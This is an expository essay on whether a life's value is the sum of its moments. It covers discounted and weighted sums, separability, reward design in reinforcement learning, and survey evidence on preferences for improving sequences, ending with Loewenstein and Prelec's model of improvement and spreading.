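# Preferences over the shape of a life and over sequences of experiences

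## What it means to add up a life moment by moment

People often care about the order of good and bad times as well as the amount of each. Many would say that a life that begins in hardship and improves is better than one that declines into hardship, even if both held the same amounts of happiness and misery. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied these preferences for decades, and computer scientists have joined them more recently. The usual way to score a stretch of time mathematically is to give each moment a number and add the numbers up. Whether such a sum ignores order, as it first appears to, depends on which sum one uses and what the numbers stand for.

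We can score each of three days in a person's life by how well she is doing that day. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 in one version and 3, 2, 1 in another, both add up to 6. Could anything make one version better than the other?

Someone who answers yes might mean that later days count for more than earlier ones, or that improvement over time has value beyond that of the individual days. Or he may think the scores are wrong, because a good day feels better after two poorer ones than it would at the start. In that case he objects to the scores but not to adding them.

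The scores measure momentary well-being, which is how well a person is doing at a given time. Lifetime well-being is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, rather than how admirable it is or how useful to others. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman asks whether a good week is just a week in which the good days outweigh the bad, and a good life just a string of good years. If well-being is additive, the answer is yes. Well-being is additive in his sense if the values of the moments must add up to the value of the whole life, whether one scores the moments first and totals them or starts with the value of the whole life and divides it among them.

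An additive objective scores a sequence (a series of outcomes or experiences in a fixed order) by summing one value per time step, possibly with a weight that depends on the date. Brown's *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* first states the additive view more loosely, as the thesis that momentary well-being fully determines lifetime well-being. Read literally, this thesis is too broad because momentary scores determine more than their total. Three daily scores, for example, also determine which day was best and how steeply the scores rose.

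### Plain, weighted and discounted sums

Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the scores of the three days. The plain sum is

V = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

and it gives 6 to both sequences. No reshuffling of the days can change it. Dorsey (2015) names two principles that the plain sum satisfies together. Intralife aggregation holds that the welfare of a whole life is an aggregate of its momentary welfare. Temporal neutrality holds that the date of a good moment makes no difference, in itself, to what that moment contributes.

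A sum with time weights gives up neutrality and keeps the adding:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the rising sequence (1, 2, 3) scores 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and the falling one (3, 2, 1) scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Reversing the weights swaps the scores. So a preference for rising sequences does not, on its own, count against additive objectives. Even some rules that seem to be about shape are weighted sums. For example, a rule might add a bonus for improvement to the plain total, equal to the last day's score minus the first day's. The result is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + (u₃ − u₁) = u₂ + 2u₃, a weighted sum with weights 0, 1 and 2. It gives the rising sequence 8 and the falling one 4.

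Discounting uses weights that fall with time. In exponential discounting each weight is the same fraction δ of the one before:

V = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃, with δ between 0 and 1

At δ = 0.9, the rising sequence scores 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23 and the falling one scores 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. The gap is 2(1 − δ²), which is positive for every δ below 1, so the falling sequence scores higher however mild the discounting. Economists often write δ as 1/(1 + ρ) and call ρ the discount rate; at δ = 0.9, ρ is about 11 percent per day.

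The same thing happens with any list of events whose values do not depend on their dates. If a better event comes later than a worse one, swapping them gives the better event the larger weight and raises the total. Repeated swaps put the events in order from best to worst. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) points out an odd implication of this, which is that a person who discounted everything this way would want her standard of living to decline and her health to deteriorate, given fixed lifetime amounts of each.

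There are good reasons to care less about a later benefit, such as the chance that it will never arrive. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish these reasons from time preference, which is the preference for having the same utility sooner. The three days and their scores are certain in the example, so only time preference is left to justify the falling weights.

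### Separability

All three sums share a property that matters more for what follows than the choice of weights. A preference is separable if the ranking of two sequences does not depend on the periods in which they are the same. Compare (1, 3, 2) with (3, 1, 2). The third day is identical, so a person with separable preferences who favours the first of these must still favour (1, 3) over (3, 1) when the third day changes to 0, or to 50, in both. Any weighted sum behaves this way, because the third day adds the same amount to each side and cancels. (With some further conditions the implication also runs the other way, from separability to a sum.)

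A person who hates sudden drops might score a sequence by its total minus the largest drop from one day to the next. When the third day is 2, she gives (1, 3, 2) a score of 6 − 1 = 5 and (3, 1, 2) a score of 6 − 2 = 4. When the third day is 0, she gives (1, 3, 0) a score of 4 − 3 = 1 and (3, 1, 0) a score of 4 − 2 = 2. Her ranking flips even though the only change is to the third day, which is the same for both sequences in each pair. Adding up daily scores can't reproduce this pattern, however the days are weighted or the scores rescaled.

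Failures of separability are easy to find in ordinary life. Frederick and colleagues describe someone choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Separability over meals requires that her choice not depend on whether she ate Italian last night or expects to tomorrow, which is a strange requirement. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, remark that additivity over time has never seemed compelling as a norm, because what a person consumes at one time can reasonably change what she gets out of consuming at another.

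But the restaurant case is easy to repair if we score each evening by how much she enjoys it instead of by what she eats. A second Italian dinner in a row then gets a lower score. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish two assumptions. Under consumption independence, a person's well-being in one period does not depend on what she consumes in any other, and the restaurant case violates this. Under utility independence, once each period has a well-being score, the pattern of scores matters only through discounting. This rules out, for example, preferring a flat profile of well-being to one that rises and falls sharply but has the same discounted total. Economists have rarely discussed or challenged utility independence, and it has content only if the scores are taken literally as well-being experienced at the time. An experiment with dinners or wages can therefore fairly quickly refute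 a model that adds up dinners or wages, but to refute one that adds up momentary well-being, it must also show that the daily scores were right.

### How the discounted sum became the default

Nineteenth-century economists explained choices over time by several motives. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae named the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added a systematic failure to imagine future wants. According to Frederick and colleagues, Paul Samuelson's 1937 article combined all these motives into a single discount rate. The resulting model, discounted utility, is the exponential sum above.

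*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility on a scale where differences between levels mean something, and that choice over time was a means to that end. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spreads her spending over it. Suppose she maximises the discounted sum of her utility, which in continuous time is the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is her rate of spending at time t, U its utility and π her discount rate. An economist who knows π and the interest rate can then work backwards from her spending to the shape of U. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, and he disclaimed any link between this utility and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy.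 Since nobody had tested it, Frederick and colleagues attribute its adoption to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the model a foundation in axioms. He considered a person who ranks whole programs of consumption stretching into an infinite future, and proved that a few simple postulates about her ranking imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the heart of the system as two conditions:

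- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** How a person trades today off against tomorrow does not depend on what comes after. This is separability for the first two periods.
- **Stationarity.** If two programs begin with the same item, she can delete it from both and move everything else forward by one period, and her ranking stays as it was.

Stationarity carries the separability of the first two periods along the whole sequence and also forces the ratio between neighbouring weights to be constant. With some technical conditions, the two together are equivalent to exponential discounting. (Koopmans's own version had gaps. He never said which programs the person was ranking, and his axioms had the unintended consequence that utility must be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues repair both, and the intuitive conditions survive.)

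Over an infinite future, a δ of 1 or more would give a constant good life an infinite total, and the sum could no longer rank programs. A life of fixed length creates no such problem, and Frederick and colleagues point out that nothing in the model stops an economist from applying it with a zero or negative discount rate. At δ = 1.1, the rising sequence scores 6.83 and the falling one 6.41. So always wanting the better day later is inconsistent with positive discounting, which economists nearly always assume, but it is consistent with exponential weights and therefore with additive objectives in general.

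*Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) still describes discounting delayed utilities as the guiding principle for evaluating policies with future effects.

### Rewards that look back

A discounted sum is also the standard objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. In the field's terms, the state of a patient recovering from an illness is her condition today, say a 2. Her action is what she does about it, such as resting or going to work. Her trajectory is the full sequence of her states and actions.

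A Markov reward scores each day from that day's state and action alone. If the patient is at 2 and rests, she gets the same score in the rising sequence, where she was at 1 yesterday and is recovering, as in the falling sequence, where she was at 3 and is relapsing. A history-dependent reward can use everything that has happened so far, so it can include a bonus for any day that improves on the day before.

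But if a nurse writes yesterday's condition on today's chart, and the state is the whole chart, the bonus again depends only on the current state. This method, called state augmentation, adds a summary of the past to the state so that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov in the larger state. It works even for the person who hates a crash. Her chart has to show yesterday's score and the worst drop so far, and each day's reward is that day's score minus any amount by which that day's drop exceeds the worst earlier drop. For (1, 3, 0) the rewards are 1, 3 and −3, which sum to 1, as before.

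So a preference that no weighted sum of daily well-being can express may still be expressed as a sum of daily rewards, but those rewards no longer measure how well the person is doing each day. The −3 on the last day, for example, depends partly on the day before. This may not matter to a programmer who needs an objective to optimise, but a philosopher who accepts such rewards as the measure of a life has given up the claim that a life is only as good as its moments.

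### Choosing, remembering and being better off

Evidence about order can be relevant to what people choose in advance, how they judge an experience afterwards, or what is good for them, and these can differ. The patient might choose the treatment that starts badly and ends well, later remember it as the worse of the two she has tried, and be wrong on either occasion about which did her more good.

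Choices between sequences show most directly what people want beforehand. They show how people will judge the experience later only if people predict their own reactions well. They are even weaker evidence of what is good for the chooser, because she may want the days to get better so that she can look forward to the best one. That anticipation improves the early days, so the fault would again lie in the scores given to those days. However, Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from discounted utility generally do not think they have made an error, and a preference that someone stands by on reflection is better evidence of what is good for her than a slip would be.

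A retrospective rating is a single overall judgment that people give of an experience after it has ended. It can help predict their next choice if they choose by what they remember. It is harder to establish whether the rating tracks how good the experience was for them. When the rating disagrees with the sum of their moment-by-moment reports, the sum may be the wrong measure or they may remember the experience poorly, and researchers cannot determine which from the disagreement alone.

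Judgments about other people's lives, and philosophical arguments about cases, directly concern what is good for a person. They are therefore the natural evidence for the shape-of-a-life hypothesis, the claim that the order of good and bad times in a life can itself make that life better or worse. The standard case is Velleman's pair of lives, one rising and one falling. The weakness of such evidence is that the lives have equal total well-being only by stipulation. A reader who prefers the rising life may be tacitly assuming that joys and miseries are deeper in maturity than in childhood, an objection that Velleman raises and rejects. Even a correct judgment about which life is better doesn't predict what people will choose for themselves next month or how they will remember it.

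## Choices between sequences described in advance

Most of the evidence that people want things to improve comes from surveys in which researchers describe two sequences and ask respondents which they would rather have. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles*, asked museum visitors to compare salaries for otherwise identical jobs. In one question, the salary gradually either rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years or fell from $27,000 to $23,000, and 83 percent chose the rising one.

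Economists find this strange because the falling salary can pay for everything that the rising one can. Suppose pay changes by $1,000 a year. A worker on the falling salary can save $4,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, then draw on her savings in the last two years, and always have as much to spend as a worker on the rising salary. At 5 percent interest, she ends up with about $1,080 left over. Loewenstein and Sicherman explained this to respondents in case they had missed it, but Loewenstein and Prelec report that the explanation made little difference. Some respondents may have doubted that they would save the money. In any case, wages are a poor test of how people want their well-being to run over time, because people don't have to spend their pay when they receive it.

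### Two dinners and an abrasive aunt

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates whether they would prefer a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant or at a local Greek one, and 86 percent preferred the French. Of these, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when they were offered both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57 percent wanted the Greek dinner first. So at least 37 percent of those who preferred French wanted that dinner sooner when it was the only one offered, but later when it came with a Greek one.

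No set of time weights fits those people. Wanting the single dinner sooner implies that the first month has the larger weight, and wanting the better of two dinners later implies that the second month does. But it isn't clear that a rule sensitive to order would fit them better. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home most nights, so the questions about a French dinner alone and a French dinner plus a dinner at home describe almost the same two evenings. Anyone with a fixed ranking of pairs of evenings should give the same answer to both, whether or not that ranking comes from a sum. Loewenstein and Prelec treat the switch as a framing effect, in which mentioning the other evening reminds people that they are choosing between sequences. On that reading, the result counts against the view that people have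 settled preferences about timing, including a settled preference for improvement.

The same researchers asked 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum to schedule two weekend trips to a city where they used to live. They had to spend one weekend with former colleagues they liked and the other with an irritating, abrasive aunt who cooked horribly. When the trips fell on this weekend and the next, 90 percent put the aunt first. When one trip was this weekend and the other 26 weeks away, only 52 percent did. When both trips were half a year away but one week apart, 83 percent did.

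Loewenstein and Prelec call this the magnet effect, because the two visits seem to affect each other only when they are close together. They also conclude that time weights cannot explain it, but their argument assumes that people would put the aunt first in every pair of neighbouring weekends. The weights would then rise every week, so week 26 would have a higher weight than today. The survey asked about only two such pairs. At least 18 of the 48 respondents put the aunt first when the visits were a week apart and the friends first when they were 26 weeks apart, which requires a lower weight for week 26 than for today. Weights of 1 for this weekend, 1.1 for the next, 0.8 for week 26 and 0.9 for week 27 would fit someone who made those choices and also put the aunt first in weeks 26 and 27, though it's hard to see why anyone would weight the weekends that way. Exponential weights could not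 fit these choices, because they either rise every week or fall every week.

Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, raise another doubt about the aunt example. People may want to get her visit over with, and they might say so even if the question never mentioned the friends. The 90 percent figure would then reflect how people feel about unpleasant events rather than about sequences.

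### Dinners over several weekends

The clearest failure of separability comes from 37 Yale undergraduates who chose between schedules for three weekends. They compared A with B, and then C with D:

| Schedule | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French restaurant | Home | Home |
| B | Home | French restaurant | Home |
| C | French restaurant | Home | Lobster dinner |
| D | Home | French restaurant | Lobster dinner |

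Loewenstein and Prelec report that 84 percent of the students preferred B to A, but only 46 percent preferred D to C, although B and D both postpone the French dinner. At least 38 percent of the students therefore postponed the dinner in the first pair but not in the second. Because the third weekend is the same within each pair, no weighted sum of the separate values of the weekends can fit both of these students' choices.

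A natural guess is that people dislike drops from one weekend to the next. But D is the only schedule in the table without a drop, so people who dislike drops should be especially keen on D, and the students moved away from it. Loewenstein and Prelec then tested whether neighbouring weekends mattered at all. They stretched each schedule to five weekends by putting a dinner at home between the first and second weekends and another between the second and third, and showed the new schedules to 51 museum visitors. In their 1993 paper, 88 percent preferred B to A and 51 percent preferred C to D. (Their 1991 paper has 49 percent for C, so it's safest to call that choice a tie.)

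In the longer version, an evening at home always comes right before the lobster dinner, so the lobster is the same step up in C as in D. If we score each weekend and add a bonus or penalty for every change from one weekend to the next, the lobster adds the same amount to both schedules, and the switch remains unexplained. A reward that depends only on the current and previous weekends therefore fails here for the same reason as one that depends only on the current weekend.

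Loewenstein and Prelec think that people want good events spread over the period as well as wanting things to improve, and they built a mathematical model from these two motives. B puts the only treat in the middle and C puts one at each end, whereas A and D bunch the treats together or leave a long stretch without any. Someone who wants to keep adding up momentary well-being can reply that a French dinner is less enjoyable when an even better dinner follows soon after. This would lower the score for the French dinner in D, so the choices could still fit a sum of momentary well-being. The reply is less convincing when the two meals are two weeks apart, as in the longer version, but the survey recorded only which schedule people picked, not how much they expected to enjoy each evening.

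The length of the period people have in mind also matters. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for free dinners. The median time planned for the second dinner was eight weeks away among visitors with no deadline, twelve weeks among those with a four-month deadline, and 26 weeks among those with a two-year deadline. A deadline can only rule out late dates, so it should never make anyone wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that the deadline gave people a definite period over which to spread the dinners.

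### Why people might want things to improve

Several explanations predict that people will prefer sequences that improve, but they differ on when this preference should appear and on whether it is evidence against the view that a sequence's value is the sum of its momentary well-being.

People may enjoy looking forward to good events and dread bad ones. Putting the best event last gives them more time to savour it, and putting the worst one first shortens the dread. If so, people should also postpone a single pleasant event and hurry a single unpleasant one. They often do hurry unpleasant events. In one study that Loewenstein and Prelec describe, nonsmokers said how much money they would want today in return for smoking a pack of cigarettes now or in one, five or ten years, and they asked for more the longer the delay. Savouring seems weaker, since only 20 percent of the students who preferred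 the French dinner wanted to wait for it when it was offered by itself. Dread also doesn't easily explain why a wider gap failed to make people keener to see the aunt first. Waiting half a year for her visit should be worse than waiting a week, unless people hardly think about a visit so far off.

Savouring and dread are consistent with summing momentary well-being, since looking forward to the French dinner raises well-being on the days before it.

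Another explanation combines adaptation with loss aversion. People judge each experience against what they are used to, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Suppose someone adapts each day to the previous day's level, and a drop hurts twice as much as an equal rise pleases. Then the sequence (1, 2, 3) gives her two gains worth 1 each, and (3, 2, 1) gives her two losses worth −2 each. With a single dinner, there is no earlier dinner to adapt to, so this explanation predicts a stronger preference for improvement in sequences than in single events. For this reason, Loewenstein and Prelec expected people to choose a later date for the French dinner when it was part of a pair. However, if people adapt from one period to the next, as in this example, the explanation makes the wrong prediction about the lobster dinners.

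Loewenstein and Prelec point out that loss aversion could affect these choices in two ways. People might imagine living through the sequence and correctly foresee that declines will feel bad. Or they might dislike a list of salaries just because the numbers go down, whatever it would be like to live on those salaries. Momentary scores can include the feelings that people foresee, but if people are only reacting to how the list looks, we may learn little about their well-being from their choices.

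Contrast is closely related. A good meal may be better after a poor one because the diner compares them. But she might also compare a poor meal today with the good one she expects next month, which would make the poor one worse. So contrast favours improving sequences only if comparisons with the past have more effect than comparisons with the future, which Loewenstein and Prelec consider plausible.

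Recency concerns memory. If people imagine looking back on the whole sequence, the last event may stand out and count for more, as it does in many ratings given after an experience. Ross and Simonson asked people to choose between winning $85 and then losing $15, and losing $15 and then winning $85. Both orders leave people $70 ahead, but according to Loewenstein and Prelec, respondents overwhelmingly chose to end with the win. Recency and adaptation both explain this easily. Under adaptation, people who win first get used to a higher level and then experience the $15 as a loss from it. A rule that gives more weight to the last event is still a weighted sum.

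Hsee and Abelson had people play a game in which their chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds, and then asked how satisfying the game was. Loewenstein and Prelec report that players liked the game better when their chances rose, and that the direction made more difference when the change was faster. This is hard to explain if people care only about the size of the improvement or only about the ending. It fits better with the idea that they notice change as it happens. But the players rated a game and did not choose between sequences, so the study can't show that people would choose a fast improvement over a slow one.

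Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that many respondents imagine how a sequence would continue, although the explanations so far assume that they consider only the values given. Someone who sees (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2) may extend them to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4, 3, 2, 1. The rising sequence then has the larger total, so she would prefer it even if she cared only about the total. Researchers often tell respondents not to extrapolate, but respondents may still treat a salary's fall over five years as evidence about the sixth year.

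The newest proposal comes from reinforcement learning. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) suggests that people choose goals to maximise expected prediction error. A prediction error is the reward a person has just received, plus her discounted estimate of the rewards still to come, minus her earlier estimate of both together. Her expected prediction error is the discounted sum of these errors over the future. Someone who maximises it looks for pleasant surprises and loses interest in a goal once she knows how to reach it. Gershman argues that, until she reaches the goal, her prediction errors are roughly the rate at which her prospects are improving, and that this is why people prefer increasing rewards. He also cites a gambling experiment in which people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors.

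But most of the prediction errors cancel when we add them up. Gershman shows that the sum is the discounted value of the rewards minus the person's initial estimate of that value. His derivation holds her estimates fixed, or nearly fixed, while she collects the rewards. So if she starts a rising sequence and its reverse with the same estimate, she must prefer the falling one, as a discounter would. She can prefer the rising sequence if she starts it with a lower estimate, or if her estimates adapt to the rewards she has been getting, but then the prediction-error account is largely the older adaptation account in new notation. Survey respondents also see the whole sequence before they choose, which leaves little room for surprise.

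### How the question changes the answer

Nearly all the early studies asked people to choose between or rate sequences with different trends. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that this draws attention to the trend and therefore to the reasons for liking improvement. There are also good reasons to want a decline (later rewards might not arrive, and money received early can earn interest) and good reasons to want a flat sequence (a third massage in a month may be less enjoyable than the first). They expected other ways of asking to draw attention to these reasons, and ran a series of studies to test this.

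The first participants built the sequences themselves. At a Pittsburgh court, 100 people waiting for possible jury duty spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years, and 90 MIT undergraduates spread 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five. About half of the sequences were flat or nearly flat, and the rest were split almost evenly between improving and declining. Headaches were the main exception. The MIT students put an average of 7.8 of their 20 headaches in the first year, and 56 percent of the students made an improving sequence.

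Whether people saved their massages for later was almost unrelated to whether they took their headaches early, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.05. The two should have gone together if people had a general taste for improvement or applied a single discount rate to everything. *Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* reported a similar result in 2019. Its participants generally preferred ascending sequences, although 17 preferred descending ones. A person's preference when rating sequences did not predict whether she would take her favourite items first or last when she chose the order herself.

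Frederick and Loewenstein then asked 181 Princeton undergraduates to compare two offers of payment for taking part in a study. One laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. Another would pay $1,000 now, and the students had to fill in the payment in a year that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone who liked improvement for its own sake could have accepted less than $2,000. Only four students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

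They also repeated the dinner question with a larger sample of 340 people. Half said which order they preferred, and they split almost evenly, with 51 percent putting the French dinner last, compared with a modest majority at Harvard. The other half said which order they would pay more for, and 37 percent chose the one with the French dinner last. When 140 Princeton students answered both questions, 131 gave the same answer twice, and about two thirds wanted the French dinner first. Of those asked about paying first, 76 percent said they would pay more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56 percent of those asked about preference first.

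The gap between choosing and pricing was wider for unpleasant tasks. Frederick and Loewenstein described an experiment with three sessions on consecutive days. One session involved a painful electric shock and a blood sample, another involved ninety seconds with one hand in ice water, and another involved counting the word "the" in some paragraphs. Of 131 students who chose an order, 73 percent wanted the worst session first. Yet students who stated the smallest payment they would accept asked for about the same amount whichever order they faced. Of another 150 students who priced both orders, 65 percent gave the same price for each.

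These students may still have had a real preference. A choice shows only which order someone prefers, while a price also shows how much she cares, and a person can want the shock on Monday without wanting it enough to change her price. This would explain equal prices but not a reversal, which Frederick and Loewenstein found when they asked 242 people in Boston about eating three ounces of ketchup. Of those who chose a date, 81 percent wanted to eat it the same day rather than the next day or three months later. Of those who named a price for each date, only 14 percent would have eaten it for less money the same day than on the later dates.

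Pricing isn't a neutral measure either. Having to name a price makes a person think about interest rates and what is reasonable to charge for a delay, which have little to do with which evening she would enjoy more. So the studies don't show that the preference for improvement isn't real, but they do make it hard to cite the percentages from choice studies as a measure of how much people care about order.

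### Money with and without a source

The wage result doesn't carry over to money in general. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) describes two studies with real financial incentives. People chose between sequences of payments with no stated source, such as $32 followed by $16 or the same amounts in reverse. In the first study 80 percent preferred the falling sequence to the rising one, and in the second 62 percent did. This is consistent with discounting, but discounting also implies that people should prefer the falling sequence to two equal payments of $24, and 66 percent did in the first study and 40 percent in the second.

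Scholten and colleagues list the ways these studies differ from the wage survey. In the survey, museum visitors saw large salaries with a stated source, shown as columns on a chart. In the later studies, students saw small sums with no stated source, printed in a grid. Nobody has established which difference matters most.

How strongly people prefer rising payments depends partly on the source of the money. Duffy, Smith and Woods (2015), in *How does the preference for increasing payments depend on the size*, gave 384 students a choice of six payment plans, each lasting six years and paying the same total. Option 1 was flat, and options 2 to 6 rose more and more steeply. Some students were told the money was a salary, and others that it came from a relative who had won the lottery. At an average of $57,000 a year, the mean choice was 3.2 for the salary and 2.5 for the lottery money. Students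 also chose somewhat steeper plans when the sums were larger. To discourage students from extrapolating the trend, the researchers stated that payments from the seventh year on would be the same under every plan. But no plan had falling payments, so the flat plan was the closest option for students who wanted the larger payments first, and we can't infer from the averages how many preferred a rise to a fall.

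Duffy and colleagues tested one explanation for why people treat salaries differently from lottery money, which is that workers forget how hard a job was and later infer it from the pay they accepted. Under this theory, low pay at the start makes the work seem to have been easy, and this should matter most for middling salaries. The gap between salary and lottery money was largest at $57,000, consistent with the theory, but it was larger at $17,000 than at $37,000, which the theory doesn't predict.

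A simpler possibility is that people like what they expect, and they expect wages to rise. Gretchen Chapman's 1996 comparison of health and money supports this. Over a whole lifetime, her respondents preferred money to increase and health to decline, which is roughly what happens to most people. It's hard to believe that they valued declining health for its own sake or had separate rules for the shape of each sequence. They may have pictured an ordinary life and found the reverse pattern odd. But expectation can't be the only cause, because Frederick and Loewenstein count Chapman's later study of health sequences among those in which people preferred improvement.

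The savings argument favours taking the larger payment first, and people who do so can then spend the money in any order they like. So the results for unlabelled money, like the wage results, don't test how people want their well-being to change over time. They mainly test discounting, which doesn't explain them especially well. Manzini, Mariotti and Mittone (2010), in *Choosing monetary sequences*, found that discounting alone could not explain almost 30 percent of choices between money sequences, however much they let the discount function vary, and that the exceptions followed regular patterns.

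Scholten and colleagues offer a neat example. Would you rather have $1,000 in two years, or $500 in one year and another $500 in three? Write r for the annual interest rate. The two smaller payments have the higher present value if

500/(1 + r) + 500/(1 + r)³ > 1,000/(1 + r)²

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r)³/500 gives (1 + r)² + 1 > 2(1 + r), which simplifies to r² > 0. So the split payment is worth more at every interest rate except zero, including negative rates. Yet 71 percent of 429 Americans and 79 percent of 321 British respondents took the single payment. Scholten and colleagues think people like to reach the full amount sooner. But when they ran a version with smaller sums and spelled out the years in which each plan paid nothing, a majority preferred the split payments. Listing the zeros doesn't change either sequence of payments, so this is another case in which the description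 changed the choice.

*A Mathematical Analysis of the Improving Sequence Effect for Monetary Rewards* (2018) contains a proof about payments that rise or fall in equal steps and add up to a fixed total. If each payment is multiplied by a discount factor that depends only on its date, a steeper rise always lowers the present value. The paper calls such discount functions separable and concludes that a preference for rising payments requires a non-separable one. The lobster dinners violate a different kind of separability, in which the value of a sequence is the sum of one number per date. In the paper's example of a non-separable discount function, a payment of x at time t is worth x·e^(−0.1t/x²) today, so large payments lose less from waiting than small ones do. Payments of 2, 2 and 2 at times 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 5.71 in total, and payments of about 1.46, 2 and 2.54 are worth 5.72.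 The rising sequence is worth slightly more, even though its value is still a sum of one number per date.

### Real rewards and imagined feelings

Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experiments on rising payments, including their own, involve no real money. They reply that earlier research found little difference between real and hypothetical money in measurements of time preference, and that actual wages rise faster than productivity, which they think could hardly continue if workers didn't want it. But employers may have their own reasons for raising wages this way, since a worker who expects higher pay later is less likely to leave.

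In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* (Blanchard, Wolfe, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014), three monkeys chose between sequences of five real rewards with the same total. All three preferred the rising sequence (1, 2, 3, 4, 6) to five rewards of 3.2, and preferred the equal rewards to the falling sequence (6, 4, 3, 2, 1). These choices count against discounting, and also against the idea that the preference exists only because survey questions invite it. They don't show that the monkeys cared about the shape of the sequence, because an animal that only added up the rewards, giving extra weight to the last one, would make the same choices.

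A hypothetical choice is good evidence of what someone would pick if she met the same options in the same format, provided that she takes the question seriously. If a large share of respondents switch when a researcher changes only the third weekend, which is the same in both options, then those respondents are not adding up fixed scores for dinners, even though the dinners are imaginary. But a choice can't establish whether the chosen sequence would be better for people, or even whether they think so. Frederick and Loewenstein report a study by Hsee in which people compared four dinners worth $20, $27, $38 and $50, in that order, with four worth $50, $42, $33 and $20. The declining dinners were worth $10 more in total. Although 68 percent predicted that the rising dinners would be the better experience overall, 51 percent chose the declining ones.

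The predictions can be wrong too. In another experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, people ate two jellybeans and expected the first to affect how much they enjoyed the second, but it didn't. Nor did people enjoy an average song more when it followed one they liked less. If eating one jellybean doesn't change how much people enjoy the next, a Greek dinner is unlikely to improve a French one a month later. People who save the French dinner for last because they expect the contrast to improve it are then mistaken about how much they will enjoy it, and their choice gives us no reason to change either dinner's score.

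## A mathematical model of the preference for improvement and spreading

The dinner choices suggest that people want things to improve and want good events spread over the period. Loewenstein and Prelec represent both preferences with a formula that compares each sequence with an even spread of the same total.

Suppose three weekends are worth 1, 0 and 2 to someone. The total is 3, so an even spread would have given her 1 by the end of the first weekend, 2 by the end of the second and 3 by the end of the third. Her actual running totals are 1, 1 and 3. After the second weekend she has had 1 less than the even spread would have given her, so she has more than her share still to come. In general, if U is the total over n periods, the deviation after period t is

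dₜ = (t/n)U − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ)

A positive dₜ means that the periods still to come are better on average than those that have passed, and a negative one means that they are worse. After the last period it is always zero. The value of the sequence is then

V = U + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

The sum of the deviations measures improvement. β is positive for someone who likes sequences that improve and negative for someone who likes sequences that decline. The sum of the deviations' absolute values measures how far the sequence strays from an even spread in either direction. σ is negative for someone who wants good events spread out and positive for someone who wants them bunched together. Someone whose β and σ are both zero cares only about the total.

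Loewenstein and Prelec also derive the improvement term from anticipation and memory. A treat on day 4 of 5 gives three days of looking forward and one day of looking back. If we multiply each event's value by its days of anticipation minus its days of recollection, add up the results, and halve the total, we get Σdₜ. Moving a treat one day later adds a day of anticipation and removes a day of recollection, so a positive β means that anticipation is worth more than memory.

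The deviations depend on the whole sequence, not just on steps between neighbouring periods. For example, (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0) rises twice, but every deviation is negative because at every point the future is worse than the past. Similarly, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) changes level less often than (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), but its absolute deviations add up to 3.14, against 1.71 for the second sequence, so the model treats the second as more even.

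### Reproducing the lobster reversal

Score an evening at home as 0, the French dinner as 1 and the lobster dinner as 2. With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3, the four schedules from the dinner survey come out like this:

| Schedule | d₁ | d₂ | Sum of deviations | Sum of absolute deviations | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.67 | −0.33 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
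| (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 2.8 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 2.6 |

This person postpones the French dinner when it is the only treat, but has it right away when the lobster follows. With the same two numbers, the model also reproduces the reversal in the five-weekend version, which no rule based on neighbouring weekends could do. In that version, postponing the French dinner raises the value by 0.44 when there is no lobster and lowers it by 0.16 when there is.

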